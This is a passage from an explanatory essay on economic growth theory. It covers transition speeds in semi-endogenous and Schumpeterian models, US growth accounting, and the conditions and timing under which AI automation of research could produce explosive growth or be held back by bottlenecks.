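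Letting people respond appears to make the transition even longer, mostly because Steger measures the gap in units of income, and the path that income is approaching rises by 0.9 percent a year. A country can stay almost the same amount of money behind its path for decades while the gap shrinks in percentage terms. His equations imply that the gap as a share of the path, which is how v measures it, closes at between 1.1 and 1.2 percent a year near the steady state, a half-life of around 60 years. This is faster than 0.75 percent because research pays unusually well when technology is below its path, so people move into it and speed up the recovery. Jones had found even longer half-lives than Steger's in a very similar model, where he held saving and the allocation of workers fixed.

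The simple formula still captures the main influences. When Steger varied his parameters one at a time, population growth affected the speed most, and the constants that set how productive research and production are had no effect. Preferences and the other technology parameters had some effect, which the simple formula leaves out.

Steger's second model lets research use capital as well as people, as AI research does. By his measure, the speed of convergence rises to 2.7 percent a year and the half-life drops to 25 years. Some of the difference may come from the parameter values, which he had to change, but there is good reason to expect faster convergence because research now uses capital, which can grow quickly when it is scarce.

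The transition is also less orderly. In a simulation where production permanently becomes a third less productive, capital and workers move out of production and into research. Technology rises above its balanced path and capital falls below its own, which makes further ideas less valuable relative to machines. Resources then flow back to production, but when their allocation reaches its long-run level, the two stocks are still off their balanced paths, so the correction overshoots. Income per person swings around its path for decades before settling. Steger points out that a convergence speed is of little use in such a case, and that measuring how quickly the swings die away would be better.

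He also thinks all his transitions are too quick, because in his models a worker can move from a factory to a laboratory at once and at no cost. Training a researcher takes years, so the true half-lives are probably longer.

### Does the model have a transition at all?

In models where people choose how much to invest in research, their choice depends on what they expect patents to earn later, which depends on what everyone else will do. Such a model may therefore have one path from the old steady state to the new one, many paths, or none.

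Kiema (2026), in *Modelling Policy Change in Endogenous Growth Theory*, explains how to tell whether an economy can reach its steady state and whether the model determines a single path there. Some variables, such as capital, can only change gradually. Others, such as consumption or the number of people doing research, can jump as soon as policy changes. One counts the independent directions near the steady state from which the economy would move towards it. If this number equals the number of gradual variables, there is generally exactly one set of starting values for the jumping variables that leads to the steady state. If it is larger, there are infinitely many such sets, and the model does not determine which one occurs. If it is smaller, the economy usually cannot reach the steady state.

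Kiema illustrates the last case with a model in which doubling the capital stock more than doubles output. The model has a steady state, but an economy that starts anywhere else never reaches it. A modeller who solved only for the steady state would not discover this.

Romer's 1990 model, on which much of this literature builds, has one slow variable, the ratio of capital to ideas. Romer acknowledged that he had not analysed what happens when this ratio is away from its long-run value, and expected standard tools to be enough. Kiema analysed a simplified version numerically for a range of plausible parameter values. He found exactly one transition path to the balanced path on which most people work in production. This is reassuring, but the result covers only selected parameter values and economies close to balance. The model can also have a second balanced path, on which most people do research.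 Kiema dismisses it as implausible, which is reasonable for the economies Romer had in mind. By Kiema's own counting rule, the transition path to this second balanced path is usually not unique.

Some early models avoid the problem because they have no transition. In the quality-ladder model that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published in 1991, each innovation improves a product by a fixed multiple, however good the product already is, so β is zero. Growth depends only on the current number of researchers, which can jump, so the economy moves to its new balanced path as soon as policy changes. Samuel Kortum and Tor Jakob Klette kept this property in a 2004 model with firms of many sizes, partly by assuming that a firm's research costs rise in proportion to the number of its products.

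An instant transition like this follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence of how quickly real research systems adjust. Later models dropped some of those assumptions to match data on firms more closely, which made their transitions much harder to work out. In a 2016 model by Rasmus Lentz and Dale Mortensen, for example, some firms make large innovations and others make small ones, and the share of products held by each type changes only gradually. If a reform helped more of the highly innovative firms to get started, the model would give the eventual mix of firms, but Lentz and Mortensen did not show how the economy would get there, or that it would. Transitions are even harder to work out in their 2008 model, because the future depends on the quality of every product in the economy, which no short list of variables can summarise.

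This matters because economists use such models to advise governments. A 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how much various research subsidies would raise welfare, and found considerable gains from favouring the more innovative firms. It did not analyse the transition that any of the subsidies would set off. Kiema finds this omission puzzling, because a short list of variables would probably be enough for the analysis in that model. He adds that Atkeson and Burstein's twenty-year figures have part of the same weakness, because the two economists assume that a suitable transition exists without proving that it does or that it is unique.

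The idea production function avoids all this only because it takes research input as given. Anyone can calculate the one path of A that follows from a given path of R. But the forecaster has to specify how much research people will do each year and defend that assumption separately.

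## Has the United States been on a balanced growth path?

Many economists take 150 years of roughly 2 percent growth in US income per person as evidence that the economy is close to its steady state. Jones has argued for more than two decades that it is far from one, because most recent growth came from changes that must eventually stop.

The 2 percent average covers periods with fairly different growth rates. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put growth at 1.76 percent a year before 1929, 2.5 percent between 1950 and 1973, and 1.8 percent from then until 1995. A constant-growth trend still fits the record well, and the economy returned to that trend even after the Great Depression. The same pattern can't be assumed for every country. Japan's income per person peaked at 86 percent of the US level in 1995 and later fell to 75 percent.

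Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, started from two trends that are inconsistent with a balanced growth path, on which the time people spend in education and the share of them in research both have to be constant. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school, and by 1993 more than 80 percent had. The share of workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993.

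### Jones's growth accounting

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones divides the 2 percent growth since the 1950s into these parts:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 | Constant in the long run |
| Education | 0.5 | People cannot study all their lives |
| Share of the population in work | 0.2 | Cannot exceed 100 percent |
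| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Ends when no barriers remain |
| Share of workers in research | 0.7 | Cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts as long as population grows |

Capital contributes nothing in this accounting because its ratio to output has barely changed. The economy has far more machines than in 1950, but the growth they produced counts as a result of the better technology that made the extra investment possible.

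The education figure is the rise in average schooling, slightly under a year per decade during the twentieth century, multiplied by the 5 to 7 percent that each year of schooling adds to a worker's productivity. Employment rose from about 55 to 62 percent of the population as more women took paid jobs.

These leave 1.3 points of productivity growth. Jones tentatively attributes 0.3 points of this to better allocation of talent, based on a study that estimates that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added about that much to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. For example, the future Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor graduated third in her law school class in 1952, but the only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. Jones says the figure is very uncertain, since other research found that the allocation of resources within US manufacturing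 had worsened.

The remaining percentage point of growth comes from new ideas. Jones assumes that r, the returns to research, is one third. The labour force grew by about 1 percent a year, which adds 0.33 points. The other 0.67 must come from a rising share of workers in research, which implies that this share grew by 2 percent a year. This split is the least secure part of the exercise, because Jones assumes r and infers the research share's growth from the remainder. Official counts also miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm.

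By these figures, population growth explains 15 percent of the total. Fernald and Jones, using output per hour from 1950 to 2007, attribute 21 percent to population growth, 20 percent to education and other improvements in the workforce, and 58 percent to the rising research share. The 2002 paper gave a range of 3 to 20 percent for population growth, depending on r. A lower r makes population growth less important, so uncertainty about r does little to support the steady-state interpretation. Jones also found that if a quarter of growth came from something outside his model, education and the research share would still account for at least 60 percent.

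### How temporary gains add up to a steady rate

If US growth has depended on temporary bursts, one might expect the growth rate to have fallen, but for most of the period it did not.

Jones answers that the bursts overlapped. In a Solow economy with a capital share of one third, the saving rate might rise by 2 percent every year, from 10 percent of output to 10.2, then 10.4. Each increase has only a level effect, but the next one arrives before the last one's boost to growth has faded, and together they eventually add a constant one percentage point to annual growth. This can last for decades, since the saving rate takes 35 years to rise from 10 to 20 percent. When it stops rising, growth gradually falls back.

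Jones calls this a constant growth path. All growth rates are constant, as they are on a balanced path, but the economy cannot stay on it forever. The same applies to research. If the labour force grows by 1 percent a year and the research share by 2 percent, research input grows by 3 percent and technology by a third of that, or 1 percent. The growth rate of technology alone does not show how much of that growth is temporary.

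Something similar may have happened in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Paul David found that a rising rate of investment in machines and buildings drove much of US growth in that period. Growth did not slow when that rise ended, because education and research replaced it as sources of growth. This precedent supports Jones's account by showing that an economy can grow steadily on temporary gains for generations. But his model does not explain why new sources of growth arrived in time, and in roughly the right amounts, to keep total growth near 2 percent.

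### Growth without AI

If population growth eventually becomes the only source of growth, income per person will grow 0.3 percent a year. Jones does not forecast that this will happen soon. Fernald and Jones say that nobody knows when the long run will arrive, but that growth could be much lower than in the past half century.

Some of the slowdown has begun. Americans born in the 1970s had almost 14 years of schooling, twice as much as those born in the 1880s, but later cohorts have added little or nothing to that. US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003, but by only 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018.

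The research share has plenty of room to rise. If 1 percent of workers do research and the share grows by 2 percent a year, it takes 115 years to reach 10 percent. Even if the share stopped rising immediately, growth would decline slowly. The next table shows this decline, using the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3 and assuming that growth in research input drops from 3 percent to 1 percent in year zero.

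| Years after the research share stops rising | Growth of technology | Technology compared with continued 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | same |
| 10 | 0.84% | 1% lower |
| 25 | 0.69% | 4% lower |
| 50 | 0.56% | 13% lower |
| 100 | 0.44% | 33% lower |
| Long run | 0.33% | gap keeps growing |

Growth takes 29 years to fall halfway to its new rate. (Jones tabulates half-lives from 4 to 203 years for the same model. They vary with β because he holds long-run growth at 1 percent, so a lower β implies slower growth in research input.) Whether the research share keeps rising therefore hardly matters for a ten-year forecast. A stall in education would affect growth sooner, though the workforce's average schooling would keep increasing for some time as older, less educated workers retire.

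A shrinking population would be worse. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year from now on, technology in this example would never rise more than 59 percent above its present level. Fertility in rich countries is already too low to keep their populations constant without immigration.

On the other hand, China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Jones estimates that economic development could multiply the world's researchers by three or even seven, which would eventually raise incomes by 44 or 91 percent. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Fernald and Jones add that ideas may not keep getting harder to find at the same rate. They might become easier to find, run out, or come in waves.

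### The Schumpeterian reading

Peter Howitt and others have built models in which 2 percent growth can be a true steady state even if population stops growing. They call these models Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In them, a larger economy has proportionally more products, so as the number of researchers grows, they are spread over more product lines. Within each line β is zero, so long-run growth depends on the share of resources an economy devotes to research.

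Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested Jones's semi-endogenous theory and the Schumpeterian theory on US data from about 1950 to 2000. The growth rate of the number of researchers fell more than threefold, while productivity growth showed no trend. Research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP in every year from 1957, as the Schumpeterian theory requires. They also fitted both theories to data ending between 1980 and 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. The forecasts from Jones's theory repeatedly showed a slowdown that did not happen, and their average error was almost twice that of the Schumpeterian forecasts. *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, which covers OECD countries over a century, also favours the Schumpeterian theory.

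These results depend partly on what counts as research. If military and space programmes are excluded, research spending rose steadily as a share of GDP and the growth of research staff hardly slowed, which is closer to Jones's account. Even with these figures, Ha and Howitt's own theory gave better forecasts. They defend including military research because it helped create the computer and aircraft industries, which is reasonable. But they also think that official measures of research are too narrow, and a broader measure fits their theory less well. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) shows that US investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent. If all of that counts as research, the Schumpeterian model implies that growth should have risen.

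Productivity growth in US private business slowed after Ha and Howitt's data ended, from 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent between 2003 and 2022. Jones's theory deserves only partial credit, because it had been predicting lower growth since 1980. But Ha and Howitt's theory could explain the slowdown only if the share of resources going to research had fallen, and the broad measure shows no fall. Studies of single technologies also count against their theory. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found a positive β in almost every case they studied, as high as 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, whereas Schumpeterian models require β to be zero within each product line. On balance the evidence now leans towards Jones, though two decades of slow growth could have other causes.

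Ha and Howitt concede that the whole half century may have been a transition. In that case, they argue, the long-run predictions of Jones's theory have little relevance to policy and cannot be tested. This is a fair criticism of using the 0.3 percent figure as a forecast, but less fair to the theory, which also predicts how, and how fast, the economy should approach that figure.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

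Over a much longer period, growth has not been steady. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, and it reaches infinity by 2047 if extended forward. The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of eras, based on hunting, farming and industry, each with steady growth much faster than in the one before. On either view, 2 percent growth in the United States is part of a longer rise in growth rates.

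Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI systems that could replace researchers and other workers might restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more of these systems.

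The strongest objection to extrapolating the curve is that it has fit poorly since 1900. A curve of this type that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that growth should be seven times faster in 2026 than in 1900, but growth per person at the frontier has stayed near 2 percent a year. The curve also relies on estimates of output from thousands of years ago, which are partly guesswork. World output has never grown by 30 percent a year, Davidson's threshold for an explosion. All the experts in one survey thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average to 2100, although the survey included no information about advanced AI or the longer record.

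Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. The long record is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but it is little help in predicting when, because the explanation for the acceleration also explains why it stopped.

### Where AI models start

All three accounts fit a century and a half of 2 percent growth, but they imply different effects from AI. Suppose AI permanently doubled effective research input and had no other effect. In Jones's model, this would raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, while in a Schumpeterian model it would permanently raise the growth rate. In Davidson's account, the result depends on whether AI restores the feedback from output to research.

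Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it quite possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he observes that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet apparently left the US long-run growth rate unchanged (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). The record of total growth would look the same under at least three explanations, so it does not settle whether the United States has been on a balanced growth path. A stable economy might have absorbed these inventions and returned to its path. Growth might instead have slowed without them, as Jones suggested in 2023. Or bottlenecks might have limited the gains from automation, a possibility that Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

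A wrong starting point can also distort a model's parameters. Assuming a balanced start determines the model's initial investment rates and affects estimates of r. Fernald and Jones get 0.38 by dividing technology growth of 1.61 percent by research input growth of 4.2 percent. This method is valid if both rates have been constant for a long time. In the example of a stalled research share, the true r is 0.33. Ten years after the stall, however, technology is still growing by 0.84 percent while research input grows by only 1 percent, so the same division gives 0.84. A modeller who used that figure would predict that ten times as much research eventually multiplies technology by 7, rather than by about 2.

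The choice of baseline also affects how much growth is attributed to AI. In the same example, technology growth without AI falls to 0.69 percent after 25 years. If AI kept it at 1 percent, AI would account for almost a third of that growth, but a forecaster who assumed steady growth as the baseline would conclude that AI had contributed nothing.

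## What happens to growth after AI automates part of research and production?

In the models described so far, research input grows at a rate set outside the model, ultimately by population growth. AI can change this. Research produces better chips and algorithms, which lower the cost of AI systems that do research, and a richer economy can buy more of these systems. Research input then grows with technology and output, and the strength of that feedback determines whether the economy still has a steady state.

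In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat research as a collection of tasks, some that machines can do and others that still need people. If the automated share, f, rises once and then stays constant, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, machines eventually become so plentiful that only the human tasks limit research. Automation still helps because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of one half, automating half of all research tasks eventually quadruples effective research. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology ends up 59 percent higher than it would have been without this automation, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change.

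With an elasticity of exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), the same change raises long-run growth, because capital keeps growing along with output and a higher f makes research depend more on capital. The effect can be small. If λ is 1, β is 3 and population grows by 1 percent a year, automating half of research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33 to 0.40 percent in the simplest version, where people do all the production. With an elasticity above one, machines can fully replace researchers, and capital accumulation is enough to make growth explode even without new automation. Aghion and his co-authors give this as one reason for preferring an elasticity below one.

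Automation may also continue, with AI taking over, say, 2 percent of the remaining research tasks every year. If the elasticity is again one half, effective research per person grows by 4 percent a year because people concentrate on ever fewer tasks. With λ and β at 1 and the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year, long-run technology growth rises from 1 to 5 percent, provided machines stay plentiful. The convergence speed equals λ times the growth of effective research input, so it also rises from 1 to 5 percent, and the half-life falls from 69 years to 14.

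### When partial automation causes an explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. This happens if production is fully automated and technology keeps improving. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is 1, fully automated research can cause this when β is below 1. Jones estimates that β is 0.2 for computer chips, which would meet this condition, and 3 for the US economy as a whole, which would not.

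In the Cobb-Douglas case, a Type II explosion doesn't require full automation of anything. If λ is 1 and a 1 percent rise in technology directly raises output by 1 percent, the condition is

f(research)/β × 1/(1 − f(output)) > 1

where f(output) includes the tasks that ordinary machines already do. The original proof contained a mistake, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a shorter proof written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, along with an intuitive explanation. One percent more technology raises output and investment, and eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − f(output)) percent. One percent more capital eventually raises technology by f(research)/β percent. If the product of the two is above one, an initial gain comes back larger each time it goes round the loop. If the product is below one, the gain fades.

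This condition is hard to meet at the values economists use for the whole economy. If capital already earns 40 percent of income and β is 3.1, AI would have to take over about 65 percent of the tasks people now do, in both production and research.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derived the same kind of condition in a model where AI automates simple tasks before complex ones. In their simulation, the singularity comes shortly after year 10. They expect scarce resources such as minerals to limit growth eventually, but did not include those limits in that simulation.

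### Separate loops for software and hardware

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much lower threshold by modelling AI's own technologies separately. Their model has three research sectors (software, hardware and everything else) and one sector that produces final output. In each sector, AI does some fraction of the tasks people used to do.

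The supply of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how many chips the economy can afford. AI labour can therefore increase its own supply. It lets each chip do more work when used in software research and makes chips better when used in hardware research. It also raises output when used in general research or production, and some of that output pays for more chips.

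With estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, growth is explosive if

f(software) + 5 f(hardware) + 0.53 f(general research) + f(output) > 1

The left side is the percentage by which a 1% increase in AI labour eventually raises its supply. The weights mostly come from r, the returns to research.

| Sector | Weight | What the weight reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | r of about 1 for AI algorithms |
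| Hardware research | 5 | r of about 5 for chips |
| General research | 0.53 | r of about a third, divided by labour's share of income |
| Output | 1 | Extra production, including the capital it pays for |

The division by labour's share (about 60 percent) is there because better technology also leads to more ordinary capital, which raises output further.

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.53 times that share, so the threshold is about 13 percent. Without the software and hardware terms, the threshold would be 65 percent, as in the older model. Most of the difference comes from the hardware term. At these weights, automating just over 20 percent of hardware research would alone cause an explosion, while automating all general research would not. Automating all software research brings the sum to exactly one, so a small amount of automation anywhere else pushes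 it above one. But estimates of r for software are too uncertain to rely much on that exact result.

Below the threshold, automation raises the long-run growth rate. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate of output. The effect is highly convex, and automating another 5 percentage points would push the growth rate beyond any limit.

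Davidson and colleagues warn that these results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens after enough time has passed. Growth need not double soon after AI does 8 percent of tasks, and an explosion need not be close at 14 percent. In a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to explode.

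### How automation can slow convergence

A version with one research sector shows how long the approach to a new steady state can take. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of compute, which stays fixed. There are L human researchers, and their number grows at rate n. The supply of AI labour is C × A, and AI performs a fraction f of research tasks. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research input is

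R = (CA)^f L^(1−f)

Putting this into the idea production function and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g = δ C^(λf) L^(λ(1−f)) A^(λf−β)

Taking logarithms and asking how each term changes over time, with C constant, gives

d(ln g)/dt = λ(1−f)n − (β − λf)g

Without automation, the right side was λn − βg. Automation has weakened both terms. Growth in the number of researchers does less to speed up progress, because people do only a fraction 1−f of the tasks. Diminishing returns do less to slow it down, because better software also supplies more AI labour. As long as β is greater than λf, there is a steady state, with

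growth rate of A = λ(1−f)n/(β − λf)

v = λ(1−f)n

The convergence speed is again exact for the gap in technology's doubling time. If λ and β are both 1, the factor 1−f cancels out of the growth rate but not the convergence speed. The next table uses these values, with the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year.

| Share of research automated | Long-run growth | Convergence speed | Half-life |
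|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 69 years |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 139 years |
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 690 years |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 6,900 years |

Automating 90 percent of research leaves the steady-state growth rate unchanged but multiplies the half-life of the transition to it by ten, so comparing only steady states would miss the effect. If research is fully automated, growth doesn't converge and stays at its initial rate. Convergence slows in the same way in Solow's model as the capital share approaches one.

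Progress can be fast here even when convergence is slow. Suppose the system is growing by 1 percent a year when research input suddenly rises tenfold. In one case, the extra input comes from people, and AI does no research. In the other, it comes from AI that now does 90 percent of research tasks.

| Years after the jump | Growth, no automation | Growth, 90% automated | Technology relative to old path, no automation | Technology relative to old path, 90% automated |
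|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 2.2% | 6.9% | 4.5 times | 38 times |
| 100 | 1.5% | 5.4% | 6.7 times | 490 times |

Growth in both systems converges to 1 percent a year, but the automated system is still growing at more than 5 percent a year after a century. Its eventual level gain is a factor of ten billion, which should not be taken literally. Nearly all the useful information is in the transition. Even so, the two cases are fairly similar for the first ten years, because the initial jump in research input matters more than the feedback.

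These half-lives depend on slow growth in the number of researchers. If that number grew by 20 percent a year, the half-life at 90 percent automation would be 35 years. Growth in compute, which is zero in this example, would shorten the half-life further.

The steady-state growth rate is unchanged only because r is 1. If r is below 1 and compute is fixed, automation lowers long-run growth because it replaces people with AI labour, which grows more slowly than the population. The immediate gain in research can still make automation worthwhile for a very long time. If r is above 1, automation raises long-run growth, and an explosion becomes possible when f exceeds 1/r.

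The same equations can describe chip research if A is the quality of chips and the number of chips stays fixed. With r at 5 (λ at 1 and β at 0.2) and the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year, steady-state growth is 5 percent without automation. Automating 11 percent of research tasks doubles it to 10 percent, but the transition has a half-life of 78 years. If automation doesn't change the amount of research at the start, growth reaches only 5.2 percent after ten years and 6.7 percent after 78. The rule that 8 percent automation doubles growth in Davidson and colleagues' model also compares steady states, so it can't be used to work out how long the transition takes. Transitions in that model may be faster than in this example because it has more feedback loops and faster-growing technologies.

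### The time to a singularity

Above the threshold there is no steady state, so there is no convergence speed either. The equivalent quantity is the time until the model reaches infinity. In the one-sector version, hold the number of researchers constant and write ε for λf − β, the amount by which the feedback exceeds diminishing returns. Growth is then proportional to A^ε, and technology reaches infinity after

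T = 1/(ε × initial growth rate)

The explosion condition requires only that ε be positive, but the time T until the singularity depends on how large ε is and how fast technology is growing at the start. At an initial growth rate of 110 percent a year, T is 9 years if ε is 0.1 and 91 years if ε is 0.01. At an initial rate of 10 percent, T is 100 years even if ε is 0.1.

Davidson and colleagues simulate their full model to get dates. The middle column below is the left side of their explosion condition.

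| Automation | Sum in the explosion condition | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in all sectors | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% in all sectors | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |

At 13 percent automation everywhere, the singularity is only just possible and could be extremely far away, but at 15 percent it arrives within 16 years. Small errors in the estimated weights could therefore move the predicted date by decades or eliminate the singularity altogether.

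The sum does not even rank the three cases by how soon they reach the singularity. Automating 20 percent of everything exceeds the threshold by more than automating all software research and 5 percent of the rest, but it takes three years longer to reach the singularity. Hardware has the largest weight in the sum because chip research runs into diminishing returns slowly, which matters most in the long run. Software starts out improving much faster, so feedback through software has an effect sooner. For someone who wants to delay an explosion, the simulations suggest that software research matters more over the next few years, although the explosion condition alone would point to hardware research.

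### What the six-year figure depends on

The simulations start with software efficiency growing at a continuously compounded rate of 110 percent a year, which means it triples every year. This matches an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. In the one-sector formula, halving the initial growth rate doubles the time to the singularity.

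The model also assumes that the economy is on a balanced growth path when automation arrives. If r is 1, software efficiency can triple every year on that path only if research input also triples every year. AI companies have expanded quickly, but none can triple their research effort every year for long. The recent pace of software progress may therefore be part of a transition, whereas the model assumes it could have continued indefinitely.

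The balanced start also implies investment rates of 41 and 25 percent. These rates come from requiring a consistent starting point, not from measurement. High investment lets the supply of AI labour grow quickly once automation begins. An appendix to the paper uses a slower calibration, in which the singularity comes later.

Finally, automation in the simulation arrives in a single step and then stops. The six years start on the day when AI can do all software research and 5 percent of everything else, not today. Reaching that level gradually would delay the singularity, and further automation afterwards would bring it closer, but the simulation leaves out both. Davidson and colleagues fairly describe it as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration. It gives good reason to think an explosion could take years rather than generations, but it is too imprecise to distinguish six years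 from twelve.

### Feedback takes time

The simulated dates also depend on the assumption that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that real feedback loops take time. Someone has to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help build its successor, and new chips take longer still. He calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time.

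If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvement in each round. Suppose technology starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If each round takes a year, it reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. Growth is still far faster than exponential, but technology remains finite at every date.

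A singularity is possible only if the rounds also get shorter quickly enough. Ord cites Ray Solomonoff's example of AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before, which is quick enough for a singularity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round can shrink towards zero.

This objection casts more doubt on the predicted date of the singularity than on the threshold for accelerating growth. A condition like Davidson and colleagues' can still distinguish growth that keeps accelerating from growth that settles down. But software efficiency that triples every year doubles every seven and a half months, and some rounds of AI development take at least that long. The continuous model may therefore overstate the pace of progress from the beginning, not only in the final months before the predicted singularity.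 Improvements to the software tools around an existing AI model are quicker to make, so the size of the error depends on which kind of improvement contributes most.

According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a model without randomness cannot show how uncertain its singularity date is, or how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In a few years of data, steady growth of 110 percent a year could look much like the early part of a growth explosion.

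The assumption most likely to make all these dates too early is that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, which lets abundant AI labour make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks would make each addition of AI labour less valuable, but show that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti give bottlenecks a central role in their model and also find that explosive growth is possible, but in their simulations it arrives with a 75-year delay, according to Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series.

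## Why might output respond decades later than AI capability?

An AI system that does a job better than any person raises GDP by very little if the economy's main shortages are elsewhere. The 75-year delay in Jones and Tonetti's simulations comes from what they call weak links, which are tasks that still need people and so hold back the rest of the economy. Construction and adoption cause further, probably shorter, delays that would occur even if AI could do every task.

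### When some tasks become free

Suppose AI starts doing some group of tasks at no cost and in unlimited quantity. If those tasks made up a share s of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Jones and Tonetti derive this for any σ below one, but it is easiest to understand when σ is one half, because the arithmetic is then the same as for a journey. If one stage takes up 2 percent of the travelling time and becomes instantaneous, the traveller saves 2 percent of the time and no more, however fast that stage has become. Output likewise rises once, and further growth has to come from the tasks that remain.

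Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. All cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for perhaps a third. The table applies the formula to these shares and to two larger ones.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
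| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |
| 90% | 78% | 168% | 900% | 99,900% |

The results depend heavily on σ, especially when the share is large. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour as a whole of 0.3 to 0.7. σ should be lower, because that broader elasticity also reflects firms moving tasks from people to machines when wages are high. The mid-2026 version uses 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a Bayesian Investor blog post that criticises the model.

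Computers offer some direct evidence that σ is below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their income on it. That share rose to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3 percent. Computing became so cheap that total spending on it fell relative to GDP even as its use grew rapidly.

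The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. In the second row of the table, people who did cognitive work contribute nothing after AI takes it over. If all of them moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as existing workers, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19, before any new investment. Former accountants would need years to become good electricians or nurses, so part of the gain would arrive late even if the automation were instant.

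### What past automation contributed

Over decades, machines also take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much this has contributed to US growth since 1950. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry has always needed and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a pace that halves the human share every 41 years.

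A firm gains almost nothing when it first automates a task, because it switches once the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving at the task and the worker would not have. Machines improved at their tasks faster than people did at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business and at least 9.5 points in the computer industry.

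Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) would have disappeared. Growth continued because machines took over more tasks. Improvements in the tasks they already did in 1950 would soon have run into the same limit as free software.

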